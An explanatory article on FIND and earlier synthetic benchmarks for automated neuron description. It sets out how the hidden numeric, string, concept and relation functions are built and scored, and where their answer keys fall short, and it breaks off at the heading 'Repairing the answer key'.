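# Benchmarks of Synthetic Black-Box Functions for Testing Automated Function Description

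## What these benchmarks are and why they were built

Benchmarks of synthetic black-box functions test automated interpretability tools, which are programs that describe what the parts of a neural network do. Researchers build each function themselves, so they know its correct description in advance. The tool can run the function on inputs but cannot read its code, so it has to use the outputs to describe what the function does, in words or in code. The main suite is *FIND* (Function Interpretation and Description), by Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues (2023). Its 2,275 functions range from straight lines and reversed strings to imitations of neurons in a language model. The best agent tested in the paper failed to describe 48% of them adequately.

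Such tests are needed because neural networks are so large. A network consists largely of units called neurons, each of which turns its input into a single number, its activation. One way to study a network is to find which inputs raise each neuron's activation. People traditionally did this by hand, collecting the inputs that activated a neuron most strongly and looking for what they had in common. GPT-2 XL, an early language model from OpenAI, has 307,200 neurons in the layers that this work examines, and it is tiny by present standards.

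In May 2023 Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. The OpenAI team ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one) through GPT-2 XL and recorded how strongly every neuron responded to every token. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, along with the activation values, and GPT-4 wrote a short description. GPT-4 then used the description to predict the neuron's activations on unseen text, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. According to OpenAI's summary page, which has the same title as the May 2023 paper, over 1,000 neurons received a description that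 scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly.

Low scores here are hard to interpret because the correlation looks the same whether a neuron has no simple role to describe or the method failed to detect one. Lee and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to each cause. High scores can also mislead. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treated each label as a claim that the neuron activates on all texts that refer to a concept and on no others, and found high error rates even among GPT-4's most confident descriptions. OpenAI warned that a high-scoring description could do very poorly on a different kind of text, since it only captures a correlation.

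These benchmarks were built because researchers have no ground-truth labels for the units of a real network, a problem Gordon (2024) describes in *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, an account of FIND for MIT. A constructed function comes with a known correct answer, so anyone can see when a tool has described it wrongly, and usually in which respect. This kind of test has since become common. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) lists several works, including FIND, that test descriptions on units with known concepts, and it includes similar experiments.

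### One problem from start to finish

Schwettmann and colleagues illustrate their benchmark with a function that maps a country to its capital but returns "undefined" for countries in South America. The system under test, usually a language model, is called the *interpreter*. It can run this *hidden function* but cannot see how it works. The rule that the function follows is its *ground-truth definition*, which the evaluators keep for scoring. The interpreter may be told a few facts about the function, such as the kind of input it accepts, and must find out the rest through *queries*. Each query runs the hidden function once on an input the interpreter chooses.

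Suppose the interpreter tries Japan and gets Tokyo, then tries Mexico and gets Mexico City. "Returns the capital of a country" fits both results, but an interpreter that stopped here would submit a description that is right for most countries and misses the exception. A query on Peru returns "undefined". The exception might cover Peru alone, the countries of the Andes, or a whole continent. It can't cover all Spanish-speaking countries, because Mexico returned its capital. Brazil also returns "undefined", so the exception extends beyond the Andes. Colombia returns "undefined" but its neighbour Panama returns Panama City, which suggests that the boundary follows the edge of the continent. After a few more checks, the interpreter writes its *description*: the function returns the capital of any country outside South America and "undefined" for countries inside it.

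The benchmark scores each description using the function's ground-truth definition. For a function of this type, a separate language model reads the description and picks which of three input-output pairs fits it, for instance Germany and Berlin rather than Germany and Europe or ruby and red. Some of the pairs come from the exceptional region (Peru and "undefined"), so an interpreter that never looked there can lose marks. An interpreter could run the same queries on a component of a real network and write the same description, but there would be no ground-truth definition to check it against.

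### The neuron puzzles and the text modules

FIND had two small predecessors, both from May 2023. One was a set of 19 "neuron puzzles" in the OpenAI project. Each puzzle consists of text with artificial activation values, handcrafted as if they came from a neuron with a chosen role. Bills and colleagues credit William Saunders with the idea and Henk Tillman with the work on the puzzles, and they thank Rajan Troll for attempting them as a human baseline.

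The roles seem deliberately narrow. In one puzzle, the imaginary neuron responds only to years that are historically wrong for the event in the passage. In another, it responds to language about stopping or preventing something, but only when the sentence negates it. In a third, it responds when an unusual word replaces a key word in a common idiom. Each role has a broader description ("years", "verbs of stopping", "idioms") that a careless reader of the evidence would settle for.

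Lee and colleagues reused the puzzles to compare five ways of presenting the evidence to the describing model. They generated three descriptions per puzzle and layout, and measured how close each came to the true role by comparing sentence embeddings. These are lists of numbers that a model assigns to sentences so that similar meanings get similar lists. With GPT-4 as the describer, the original OpenAI layout averaged 0.856 and their simplest layout, which shows the plain text followed by a list of the strongly activating tokens, averaged 0.866. The standard errors were around 0.005. Lee and colleagues concede that with so few puzzles the differences are on the edge of statistical significance.

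The averages also hide large differences between prompt layouts on individual puzzles. The companion page to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* marks descriptions as correct or incorrect for three of the puzzles. On the wrong-years puzzle, GPT-4 got none of three descriptions right with the original layout, because it kept describing years in historical events in general, but it got all three right with the simplest layout. These are selected examples and prove little about the method, but they suggest that similarity of wording is an imprecise way to mark answers, since "historical years" and "incorrect historical years" are worded similarly but make quite different claims about a neuron.

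A neuron puzzle has a further limit, which is that there is nothing to run. The solver gets a fixed set of texts and cannot ask how the imaginary neuron would respond to another one. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, built functions that do run. They define a text module as any function that maps text to a single number, which covers a neuron (after averaging over the tokens of a text) as well as a fitted model of how a brain region responds to language. For testing they made 54 synthetic ones. Each has a keyphrase *k* as its ground truth, such as "related to math", and computes

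f(x) = −‖E(x) − E(k)‖

where E is an off-the-shelf embedding model. The module thus returns the negative distance between the embedding of the input and that of the keyphrase, so text close in meaning to the keyphrase gets the highest values.

The interpreter was their own tool, SASC (Summarize and Score). It runs the module on every three-word sequence in a body of text, takes a random 30 of the 50 sequences with the strongest responses, and has GPT-3 summarise them into five candidate descriptions. For each candidate, GPT-3 then writes ten sentences that fit the description and ten that do not. SASC keeps the candidate for which the module's average response differs most between the two groups. The authors counted a module as solved if they read the resulting description and judged it essentially equivalent to the keyphrase. They also computed BERT-score, an automatic measure of text similarity,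 which on average ranked the methods in the same order as their judgements.

SASC recovered 88% of the keyphrases under normal conditions. It recovered 67% when the text came from a randomly chosen other dataset, which might contain few relevant phrases, and 68% when heavy random noise was added to the module's responses. With only the summary and no scoring step, it recovered 75%, 54% and 46% respectively, so checking candidates against fresh text helped most when the initial responses were noisy. Some wrong answers were close, such as "negative language and criticism" for "derogatory", but "language" for "ungrammatical" was too vague to be useful.

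Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in a set of class notes titled *Automated Interpretability*, suspect that the 88% is inflated even for the restricted setting, because the text SASC searched came from the same collection of datasets that supplied the keyphrases. For a real neuron, nobody can prepare a collection of text that is sure to contain the right topic. Singh and colleagues themselves raise a different concern, that some modules may represent their keyphrase imperfectly. A module for "ungrammatical" measures how close a sentence is to that word in an embedding space, and bad grammar might not bring a sentence much closer. The answer key would then be wrong, and the interpreter would be marked down for correctly describing what the function does. Anyone who builds hidden functions out of a trained model has to check for this.

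Unlike real modules, the synthetic ones had known answers, so Singh and colleagues could use them to check the confidence score that SASC attaches to every description. On the 54 modules, descriptions with higher scores were more likely to be right. The researchers then used the same score to compare SASC's descriptions with human ones for components of BERT, an older language model, where they had no ground truth. SASC's descriptions scored higher 61% of the time. This comparison judges SASC by its own score, but the synthetic results give at least some independent reason to trust that score.

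### FIND

Schwettmann and colleagues call both of these earlier sets "tiny evaluation benchmarks", and the most obvious difference in their own suite is its larger size. The team, from MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Northeastern University, wanted a common standard for comparing description tools before people applied them to real models. Gordon reports that they presented the work in December 2023 at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The suite has four kinds of function.

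| Kind of hidden function | Number | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric functions | 1,000 | Turn a number into another number | x ↦ ax + b |
| String functions | 1,000 | Change a string of letters | apple ↦ elppa |
| Entity functions (synthetic neurons) | 200 | Score from 0 to 1 how closely a word is associated with a hidden concept | high for "car" if the concept is road transport |
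| Relation functions | 75 | Map a word to a related fact | country ↦ capital |

The entity and relation functions imitate parts of language models most directly, but they make up only 12% of the total. A language model computes their outputs, while programs generate the numeric and string functions. Many functions have a complication modelled on behavior researchers have seen in real networks. Some entity functions respond to two unrelated concepts, as many real neurons do, and some relation functions fail on part of their inputs, like the one with South America.

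FIND also lets the interpreter gather its own evidence. In the pipelines of Bills and colleagues and of Singh and colleagues, a fixed procedure selects the examples that the describing model receives. Each function in FIND is a separate Python script that an interpreter can call any number of times, on inputs it chooses, before it gives a description. Schwettmann and colleagues call a language model that works this way and revises its hypothesis as results come in an *automated interpretability agent*. The suite can also test older, non-interactive tools.

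FIND hides each function's code, although a researcher who studies a real network can normally look inside it. The paper justifies this on the grounds that black-box description is a step in almost every existing automated method, and the only step in some. NetDissect and MILAN, two earlier tools for labelling neurons in vision networks, treat each neuron as a black box and work from the inputs that activate it. The GPT-4 pipeline does the same for text. All of these tools have to turn a record of inputs and outputs into a sentence, and FIND isolates that step. Schwettmann and colleagues acknowledge that most interpretability work takes place in a "white-box" setting, with the internals in view, and say that they intend to add problems of that type.

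They accordingly claim only that the suite tests "necessary, but not sufficient" abilities. The real test, they say, is whether a tool produces insights about real models that people can act on, which FIND does not measure. It is hard to dispute that these abilities are not sufficient, but they are necessary only for tools that depend on black-box description. A tool of that kind that cannot find a missing continent in a function with a single rule is unlikely to do better on a neuron with several tangled rules. A tool that reads a network's weights directly could fail on FIND and still be useful.

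## Building the numeric and string functions

A program called a generator produced FIND's 2,000 numeric and string functions. It picks a simple function at random, fills in its constants and sometimes alters the result. The resulting code also serves as the ground-truth definition. Schwettmann and colleagues published the generator along with the functions, so anyone can make more.

### Drawing a numeric function

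The generator starts from a library of *atomic functions*, each a single operation. Most come from standard Python math libraries. Others are activation functions, which turn a neuron's summed input into its activation. The most familiar, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

| Atomic function | Formula | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | ax + b | Straight line |
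| Periodic | sin((2π/b)(x − c)) | Wave that repeats every b units |
| Absolute value | \|x\| | V with its point at zero |
| ReLU | max(x, 0) | Flat, then rising from zero |
| Square root | √x | No real value for negative inputs |
| Rational | x/(x + a) | Close to 1 far from zero, with a break at x = −a |
| Reciprocal | 1/x | Close to 0 far from zero, with a break at x = 0 |
| Constant | a | Flat line |

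The generator next draws the constants. Some belong to the function itself, such as the period b and the shift c of the wave. It also draws a scale, which multiplies the output, and a bias, which it adds afterwards. The appendix gives both as random whole numbers between −30 and 30, but the functions printed in the paper don't quite fit that rule. One of them appears in a worked example in the preprint, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *A Function Interpretation Benchmark for Evaluating Interpretability Methods*:

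f(x) = −4.5 · tanh((2π/5.9)(x − 5.7)) + 5.2

Here the scale is −4.5 and the bias is 5.2. Since tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, this version falls from 9.7 to 0.7, almost entirely between x = 3 and x = 9. The interpreter may query anything from −128 to 128, and over about 98% of that range the function looks like one of two flat lines, even though the generator has not altered it.

Schwettmann and colleagues justify including numeric functions by arguing that an interpreter has to recognise basic mathematical operations in a network, for instance in how one neuron relates to another or in how a model represents numbers. They cite a finding by Nanda and colleagues that a small transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) had learned to use trigonometric functions, such as sines, to do clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 makes 2. But that network was trained on a single task,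 and its sines were steps in a longer calculation. The formulas of FIND's numeric functions are realistic, but their inputs are much simpler than those in a network. A FIND function takes one number and returns one number, whereas a neuron in a language model usually receives a weighted sum of hundreds or thousands of inputs.

### Four ways to complicate a line

The generator can complicate an atomic function by combining it with a second function, adding noise, corrupting part of its range, or replacing it with a small neural network trained to copy it. Schwettmann and colleagues report that each method is used for 15% of the numeric functions. If these groups do not overlap, about 400 of the 1,000 numeric functions are plain atomic ones.

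The line 3x + 4 illustrates the first three. In the table below, the noise comes from a Normal distribution (a bell curve) with an illustrative standard deviation of 2. The step function in the last column equals 0 for negative inputs and 1 otherwise.

| Input x | Clean | With noise | Corrupted on [40, 50] | Multiplied by a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | −146 | −144.7 | −146 | 0 |
| −10 | −26 | −28.4 | −26 | 0 |
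| 10 | 34 | 34.6 | 34 | 34 |
| 42 | 130 | 129.1 | 4.01 | 130 |
| 48 | 148 | 151.1 | 3.99 | 148 |
| 60 | 184 | 182.3 | 184 | 184 |

The last column is a *composition*, which in FIND's numeric part means the sum or product of two atomic functions. Both functions receive the same x, and the generator adds or multiplies their outputs. The paper writes compositions as f ∘ g, which in mathematics normally means that one function takes the other's output as its input. That would produce a different column from the one in the table. If the line took the step's output, the result would be 4 for negative inputs and 7 for the rest. If the step took the line's output, the result would be 0 below x = −4/3 and 1 above it. Since sums and products are the same in either order, the interpreter doesn't have to work out which numeric function came first.

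To keep compositions manageable, the generator draws both parts from nine functions: linear, polynomial, step, ReLU, constant, ceiling, floor, rectangle and square wave. (Ceiling and floor round a number up or down. A rectangle is a single raised block and a square wave is a row of them.) The paper's own illustration of a composition, a line plus |x|, uses a function that isn't on this list. A function from the released dataset, whose code Schwettmann and colleagues print in full, is a better guide to what an interpreter faces:

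f(x) = (−4.5x⁴ − 0.7x³ − 2.6x² + 0.4x + 3.9) · (−25.3 · r(x) + 5.2)

where r(x) equals x for positive inputs and 0.3x for the others, a variant known as a leaky ReLU. The output is 20.28 at x = 0, about 11 million at x = 10 and more than a trillion at x = 100. Far from zero the function is almost indistinguishable from 114x⁵ on the right and 34x⁵ on the left. The smaller constants only show up in queries close to zero.

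Some composed functions cannot be distinguished from simple ones by their outputs. A line plus a constant is another line, and the product of two lines is a quadratic. Any pair drawn from linear, polynomial and constant functions gives a polynomial, and no number of queries can reveal that the generator built it from two parts. This does no harm as long as the benchmark only compares outputs. But Schwettmann and colleagues also suggest using the suite to check whether an interpreter can name the components of a composed function, and for these pairs a wrong answer could fit the evidence as well as the right one.

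FIND includes composition because researchers have found that real units often respond to combinations of things. Sums and products do occur in networks, but stacking is more characteristic of them, since each layer works on the previous layer's output. For example, a ReLU neuron with a single input, a weight of 3 and a bias of 4 computes max(3x + 4, 0), which is a line inside a ReLU. FIND's numeric compositions can match this only by chance. If the step in the table switched on at x = −4/3, where the line crosses zero, the product would equal that neuron's function.

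**Observation noise.** For another 15% of functions, the script adds a random value from a Normal, uniform or Poisson distribution to every output. Schwettmann and colleagues want to know whether the interpreter can recover the underlying function and distinguish between types of noise. Repeating a query helps the interpreter recover the function, because averaging many outputs for the same input cancels out random errors.

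Averaging does not remove Poisson noise, though, because the noise takes only whole-number values from zero upwards, so its average is above zero. If that average is 3, repeated queries at x = 10 would return values such as 34, 36, 37 and 39, never less than 34, with an average of about 37. An interpreter that used the average would report 3x + 7. It could avoid this mistake by recognizing that the outputs are all whole numbers with a floor, and then looking for the lowest one. At this noise level, about one query in twenty returns the clean value of 34.

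Of the four complications, noise seems the least like anything in a trained network. A neuron normally gives the same activation every time it receives the same input. If its activations look erratic, it is probably responding to something the researcher has missed, such as an earlier word in the text, and repeating the query would not average that away. Noise in FIND is more like measurement error in an experimental science, and it tests the useful habit of checking whether a result repeats.

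**Domain corruption** replaces a function's normal output on part of the input range. The generator picks a point a uniformly from −100 to 100 and one of three kinds of interval: a finite one from a to b, everything above a, or everything below a. A finite interval has a random length between 5 and 20. The corruption applies either inside the interval or outside it.

The replacement values, which the paper describes as random, come from a Normal distribution centred on the function's mean, with a spread parameter of only 0.01, so the function is nearly flat wherever they apply. For example, 3x + 4 has a mean of 4 over the range because positive and negative inputs cancel out. If the values are replaced for inputs from 40 to 50, the function returns almost exactly 4 there instead of 124 to 154. The interpreter has to report whether such an interval exists and where it begins and ends.

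A finite corrupted interval covers only 2% to 8% of the range from −128 to 128. The number of queries needed to find one depends on the search strategy, but once a query lands inside, the corruption is usually easy to recognize, as in the outputs 121, 4, 4, 157. If the atomic function is a constant, its mean is that constant, so the corrupted interval differs from the rest only by a slight jitter. Corruption is also harder to notice where the function was already close to its mean. On the interval from −3 to 3, for example, the clean line runs from −5 to 13, so an output of 4 stands out much less.

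When corruption applies outside a finite interval, the function is flat nearly everywhere and behaves normally only in a window of 5 to 20 units. The paper's own example of corruption, which returns |x| between a and b and noise elsewhere, is of this type. An interpreter that missed the window would report a constant, which correctly describes at least 92% of the range but leaves out the function the generator started from. Open-ended intervals are easier to find because each side of the boundary covers at least 28 of the 256 units.

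The flat patch represents bias, where a model works on most inputs but fails on a particular group. Schwettmann and colleagues note that such a gap in a real model could come from biased training data. They eventually want the suite to test whether interpreters can find regions where a model is less accurate, which matters for fairness. The relation functions also have gaps, but in facts, as in the example of the missing South American capitals. The numeric version is a crude model of real bias because its edges are sharp, its failure is total, and the affected inputs form a single stretch of the number line. A face recognition system that does worse on some faces probably gets gradually worse along several dimensions at once, while still giving plausible answers. The numeric version does capture that the failure is local, so an interpreter has to search for exceptions after finding a rule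 that works.

**Approximation by a network.** For the last 15%, Schwettmann and colleagues trained a two-layer neural network with ReLU activations to copy the atomic function, then used the network as the hidden function. They trained each network on 10,000 points drawn uniformly at random between −100 and 100, going through the full set 10,000 times. The weights come with the dataset, which is a 2.7-megabyte compressed file. If that file holds all of the roughly 150 networks, each can have only a few thousand weights.

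A network of this kind can only produce straight segments joined at corners. It can represent some functions exactly. The absolute value |x| equals max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0), which is two ReLUs, and the line 3x + 4 also needs at most two. It distorts other functions. A jump becomes a steep slope, and a wave with a period of 5.9 repeats about 34 times over the training range, and each repeat needs several segments. Unlike noise, these errors are identical each time the same input is queried.

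The range also causes a problem, because the network was trained only on points between -100 and 100, but the interpreter may query up to 128. A ReLU network continues in a straight line past its last corner, so a copy of a sine could stop oscillating near 100. An interpreter that reported this would describe the network correctly but contradict the formula behind it. Singh and colleagues had the same worry about text modules that may represent their keyphrase imperfectly.

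Still, this is the only part of the numeric set where the interpreter examines something that learned its behaviour from examples. The network is tiny, with one input, and someone chose the function it had to learn, but its errors are the kind that training produces.

Gordon writes that, with these complications, the benchmark compares methods in a setting "that translates to real-world performance". This is a stronger claim than the paper's, which is that the benchmark tests abilities that are necessary but not sufficient.

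### String functions

The string functions take a piece of text and return a changed version. Typical atomic operations capitalize every letter (apple becomes APPLE), reverse the order (elppa), replace one letter with another (bpple, if b replaces a) or add more text to the string. Another, *shift_last*, moves the last letter one place forward in the alphabet, so abc becomes abd. The paper's table of examples wrongly shows it turning apple into "appld" instead of "applf", though a composed example in the same table uses the f.

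The change from abc to abd comes from Copycat, a project by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and colleagues on how people see analogies. In a typical puzzle, abc changes to abd, and the solver must decide how ijk should change. Most people answer ijl, because they take the rule to be "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". But "replace the last letter with d" fits the example equally well and gives ijd, and "replace c with d" also fits and leaves ijk unchanged. The solver has to choose the most natural rule, whereas an interpreter in FIND can enter ijk into the function and see the output.

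Of the 1,000 string functions, 30% are atomic and 70% are compositions of two operations, while only 15% of the numeric functions involve two operations. In each string composition, the second operation works on the output of the first. The generator leaves out pairs that cancel each other, such as two reversals, and combines only the simpler operations.

Take "shift the last letter, then reverse" and apply it to apple. The last letter, e, becomes f, which gives a-p-p-l-f. Reversing this gives f-l-p-p-a. In the other order, reversing comes first and gives e-l-p-p-a. The last letter is now a, which becomes b, so the result is e-l-p-p-b. Order matters for some pairs and makes no difference for others:

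| Operations | In this order | In the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Shift last letter, reverse | apple → applf → flppa | apple → elppa → elppb |
| Replace a with b, capitalise | apple → bpple → BPPLE | apple → APPLE → APPLE |
| Replace a with b, reverse | apple → bpple → elppb | apple → elppa → elppb |

In the second row, nothing is replaced if the order is reversed, because the word no longer contains a lowercase "a" (assuming case-sensitive replacement, which is Python's default). In the third row, the order doesn't matter, so an interpreter that gets it wrong has still described the function correctly.

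The table also contains an ambiguous example. Reversing and then shifting the last letter turns apple into elppb, and so does reversing and then replacing a with b. An interpreter that had tried only apple could not tell these two functions apart. The outputs match because the only a in apple is at the start and b follows a in the alphabet. For banana, the first function returns ananac and the second returns bnbnbb. A good test word has repeated letters and a different letter at each end.

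It is harder to say what the string functions imitate in a network than what the numeric ones do. Schwettmann and colleagues justify them mainly by the long tradition of using toy problems, with both letter strings and simple visual patterns, to test whether a system can work out a hidden symbolic rule. That is a reason to think the functions test reasoning, but it is little evidence that they resemble neurons. Language models normally read text as tokens, so a common word like "apple" may reach them as a single unit with no separate letters to reverse. Tokenization could also hinder a language model acting as the interpreter, since it might understand the rule and still misspell or misread "elppa".

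The operations combine in a more realistic way. Each one receives the previous one's output, as the layers of a network do. The interpreter never sees these intermediate outputs, but it would in the white-box problems that Schwettmann and colleagues plan to add. Those problems would be modeled on the work of Wang and colleagues, who traced a circuit (a group of cooperating components) in GPT-2 small that predicts which name should come next in a sentence involving two people. Schwettmann and colleagues suggest that some circuits of this type could take the form of the compositions already in FIND, with the interpreter able to examine and label each step. In the apple example, it would see "applf" before the reversal and would not have to infer the order of the two operations.

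## Building synthetic neurons and factual relations

FIND's other 275 functions deal with word meanings and facts about the world. Nobody can write a short formula for how closely "bicycle" is associated with road transport, so Schwettmann and colleagues had Vicuna-13B, a 2023 chat model with 13 billion parameters, compute the outputs. When the interpreter queries a word, the function's script adds it to a fixed instruction, sends both to Vicuna and returns a result.

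### Turning a chat model into a neuron

For the synthetic neuron whose hidden concept is road transport, the instruction tells Vicuna to return only 1 if the input is related to road transport, and only 0 otherwise. A plain yes or no would be a poor imitation of a neuron, because a neuron's activation varies by degree. The script therefore looks at how probable each answer was. At every step, a language model gives each token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, which determines the token's probability. The script finds the position where Vicuna answers 0 or 1 and computes

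s = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of the tokens 1 and 0.

If the input is "bicycle" and Vicuna assigns a probability of 39% to the token 1, 55% to the token 0 and 6% to all other tokens together, the output is 0.39 / (0.39 + 0.55), or 0.415. The percentages are invented, but Schwettmann and colleagues report an output of 0.415 for this word. Dividing by the sum of the two probabilities excludes the other 6%, and the output always lies between 0 and 1.

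The formula can also be written in terms of the logits, ℓ₁ and ℓ₀:

s = 1 / (1 + e^−(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀))

The output depends only on the gap between the two logits. A gap of zero gives 0.5, a gap of 3.8 gives 0.98 (the output for "car") and a gap of −7.8 gives 0.0004 (the output for "boat"). The curve is S-shaped, so most words get an output near 0 or 1. The paper reports outputs for two dozen words on this neuron, and only "scooter", "bicycle" and "train" fall between 0.01 and 0.95.

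The output measures Vicuna's confidence that "yes" is the right answer, although Schwettmann and colleagues describe it as a measure of how strongly a word is associated with the concept. The two are not quite the same. A bicycle is a means of road transport, yet its output of 0.41 means that Vicuna rated "no" as slightly more likely than "yes". The synthetic modules of Singh and colleagues measure a distance between embeddings instead of using a yes-or-no question, so their outputs should change more gradually with meaning.

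### Neurons with one concept and neurons with two

FIND has 140 single-concept neurons. Their concepts come from Wikidata, a free database of facts that groups its properties (types of fact, such as date of birth) by subject. The concepts include chess, insects, Berlin, the New York Times and the Holocaust. Several overlap, such as "transport" with road, rail and air transport, so an interpreter has to work out how broad the concept is as well as what it is about. A few, such as "quantity indicating a percentage" and "the relationship of an element to its class", make sense as database headings but are odd topics for a word to belong to.

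Another 60 neurons respond to either of two concepts. The builders made each one by drawing two entries from the list at random and prompting Vicuna to return 1 if the input is related to either. A neuron for "time and duration or winter sports" should give high outputs for both "decade" and "snowboard".

These functions imitate *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several distinct concepts. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes such neurons as widespread in large language models. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives examples from models that process both images and text, including a neuron that responds strongly to donuts and carrots and another that responds to people and brackets.

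A neuron like this is easy to misdescribe. An interpreter that tests "ski", "luge" and "snowboard" will report that the neuron responds to winter sports, and none of its test results will contradict that. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their tool, SASC, assumes a concise description exists, which excludes modules that respond to an incoherent set of inputs.

FIND's two-concept neurons are simpler than real ones. The instruction is the same for both concepts, so the function should respond about equally to both. If a real neuron responded strongly to one concept and weakly to another, a list of its strongest inputs might show only the first. A real neuron that responds to two related concepts, such as donuts and carrots, might also be mislabelled as responding to "food", which would wrongly predict a response to bread. Two concepts drawn at random from a list of 140 will seldom have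 such an obvious shared category.

### Facts with exceptions

The relation functions imitate a larger part of a network than a single neuron. Schwettmann and colleagues cite research by Meng and colleagues on how language models store factual associations. FIND has 25 relations, each with one intact version and two corrupted ones, for a total of 75 functions. Each of the 50 corrupted functions has an exception for the interpreter to find.

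| Relation | Exception in one corrupted version | Exception in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Country → capital | Countries in Asia | Countries in South America |
| Gemstone → colour | Red gemstones | Blue gemstones |
| Animal → main food source | Carnivores | Herbivores |
| Book title → author | Books from before 1900 | Books from after 1900 |
| Head of state → country | Men | Women |
| Person's name → most likely gender | Names beginning with T | Names beginning with S |

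Schwettmann and colleagues say that a corrupted function fails on "a small region" of its inputs. This is true when the exception is names beginning with T, but most heads of state in history have been men, so a version that fails on male heads of state fails on most valid inputs. An interpreter might then find the exception before the rule. The gemstone exceptions, unlike the others, depend on the answer. A function that fails on red gemstones never returns "red", so an interpreter could notice that a common colour is missing without testing rubies.

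In the first corrupted version of the capitals function, Vicuna is instructed to return the capital if the input is a country outside Asia and "undefined" otherwise. "Japan" and "banana" therefore produce the same output. An interpreter that started with Japan, India and China could reasonably conclude that the function has nothing to do with countries.

Once the interpreter has seen Paris and Cairo, it can use its own knowledge to tell the two cases apart. Japan is a country, so "undefined" must mark an exception. This is harder when the interpreter isn't sure whether an input is valid. If it queries the river-length function with a minor river and gets "undefined", the river might be on the excluded continent, or Vicuna might never have learned that it is a river.

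A separate output for exceptions would remove most of this ambiguity. One table of examples in the paper shows corrupted relations returning 0, which would work, but the instructions in the appendix use "undefined" for both cases.

Some relations also lack a single right answer. One maps a country to a country it borders, but Germany has nine neighbours and Iceland has none. Another maps a country to the colour of its flag, although most flags have several colours. In these cases the rule doesn't determine the output, so it depends on what Vicuna generates.

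### Checking whether Vicuna follows its instructions

Schwettmann and colleagues checked how reliably Vicuna carries out its instructions. For each of the 140 concepts, they collected ten words that people associate with it, such as "humidity", "temperature" and "atmosphere" for climate. They ran these words through the matching neuron, then ran ten distractors taken from the lists for other concepts. The average output was 0.85 for associated words and 0.08 for distractors. These averages are for single-concept neurons and exclude the 60 with two concepts.

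The researchers checked Vicuna's answers to ten inputs per relation function against Wikidata, and 91.2% were correct. The errors probably aren't spread evenly, since a small model is more likely to be right about the capital of France than about the height of the tallest skyscraper in Peru. If they were, an interpreter that made ten valid queries would have a 60% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

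An interpreter cannot distinguish an error by Vicuna from a deliberate exception unless the pattern reveals the difference. If Vicuna answered Sydney for Australia, the hidden function would map Australia to Sydney, whatever its builders intended.

### When the label and the behaviour differ

The overall averages don't show that some neurons are weak. The paper's appendix lists the results for every concept, and the table below shows six of them.

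| Hidden concept | Average output for associated words | Average output for distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Musical instruments | 0.997 | 0.042 |
| Road transport | 0.787 | 0.027 |
| Proteins | 0.399 | 0.072 |
| Hiking | 0.384 | 0.018 |
| Linguistics | 0.995 | 0.464 |
| The relationship of an element to its class | 0.893 | 0.708 |

Schwettmann and colleagues conclude that for all 140 concepts the scores "reliably distinguish" associated words from unassociated ones. This is true of the averages, which are higher for associated words even in the last row, but an interpreter sees individual words. Since most outputs lie near 0 or 1, an average of 0.384 probably means that the hiking neuron responds to about four in ten of the words that people connect with hiking. The neuron in the last row responds to most words, associated or not.

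Most of the suite's neurons are much better than this. More than 110 of the 140 average at least 0.7 on their associated words, and only five fall below 0.5. But the weak cases show that FIND's ground truth is less reliable for synthetic neurons than for numeric and string functions. A numeric function's code determines its output exactly, and a person can read it. A synthetic neuron consists of a short instruction and Vicuna's 13 billion parameters, which are as hard to read as the networks that interpretability tools are supposed to explain. The instruction names the concept the builders wanted, but Vicuna's response to it may not match that concept.

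The road-transport neuron's behaviour doesn't exactly fit any of the labels used for it. It responds strongly to common motor vehicles on roads (0.98 for "car", 0.98 for "bus" and 0.95 for "motorcycle") and about half as strongly to "scooter" (0.54) and "bicycle" (0.41). It also gives 0.13 for "train", which doesn't run on roads, and that is hundreds of times the output for "boat". In the dialogue printed in the paper, GPT-4 described the neuron as selective for ground transportation vehicles. Gordon also gives "ground transportation" as an example of a concept in FIND, although the list of 140 has only "transport" and its road, rail and air varieties.

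FIND's judge reads a description and picks which of three words fits it. The right answer is the word that represents the neuron's label, so an accurate description of the neuron's behaviour can score poorly. For example, an interpreter that thoroughly tested the neuron for "the relationship of an element to its class" would report that it responds to most words. All three options would then fit the description, and the judge would have to guess, with a one-in-three chance of being right.

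The hiking neuron could penalise careful work in a different way. Suppose, to invent an example, that it responds to "trail" and "summit" but not to "boots" or "rucksack". An interpreter that found this out might write "mountain paths and peaks, but not equipment", and would lose a mark whenever the right answer was a piece of equipment. An interpreter that saw the response to "trail", guessed "hiking" and stopped there would give a less accurate description but probably score higher, because "hiking" is what the builders had in mind.

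Schwettmann and colleagues recognise one version of this problem, warning that Vicuna may have learned social biases, so that a neuron for mathematics might, for example, give a higher output for men than for women. They say that an advanced interpreter would be able to name such a bias, but that their evaluation only tests for the exceptions they deliberately added.

A similar difficulty arises when people write the reference descriptions for parts of a real network. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compared a system's explanations of circuits in language models with those of human experts. The system appeared competitive, but its agreement with the experts concealed deeper problems with the evaluation. As a partial remedy, the paper proposes a measure that needs no expert explanation and is based on whether model components are interchangeable.

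### Repairing the answer key

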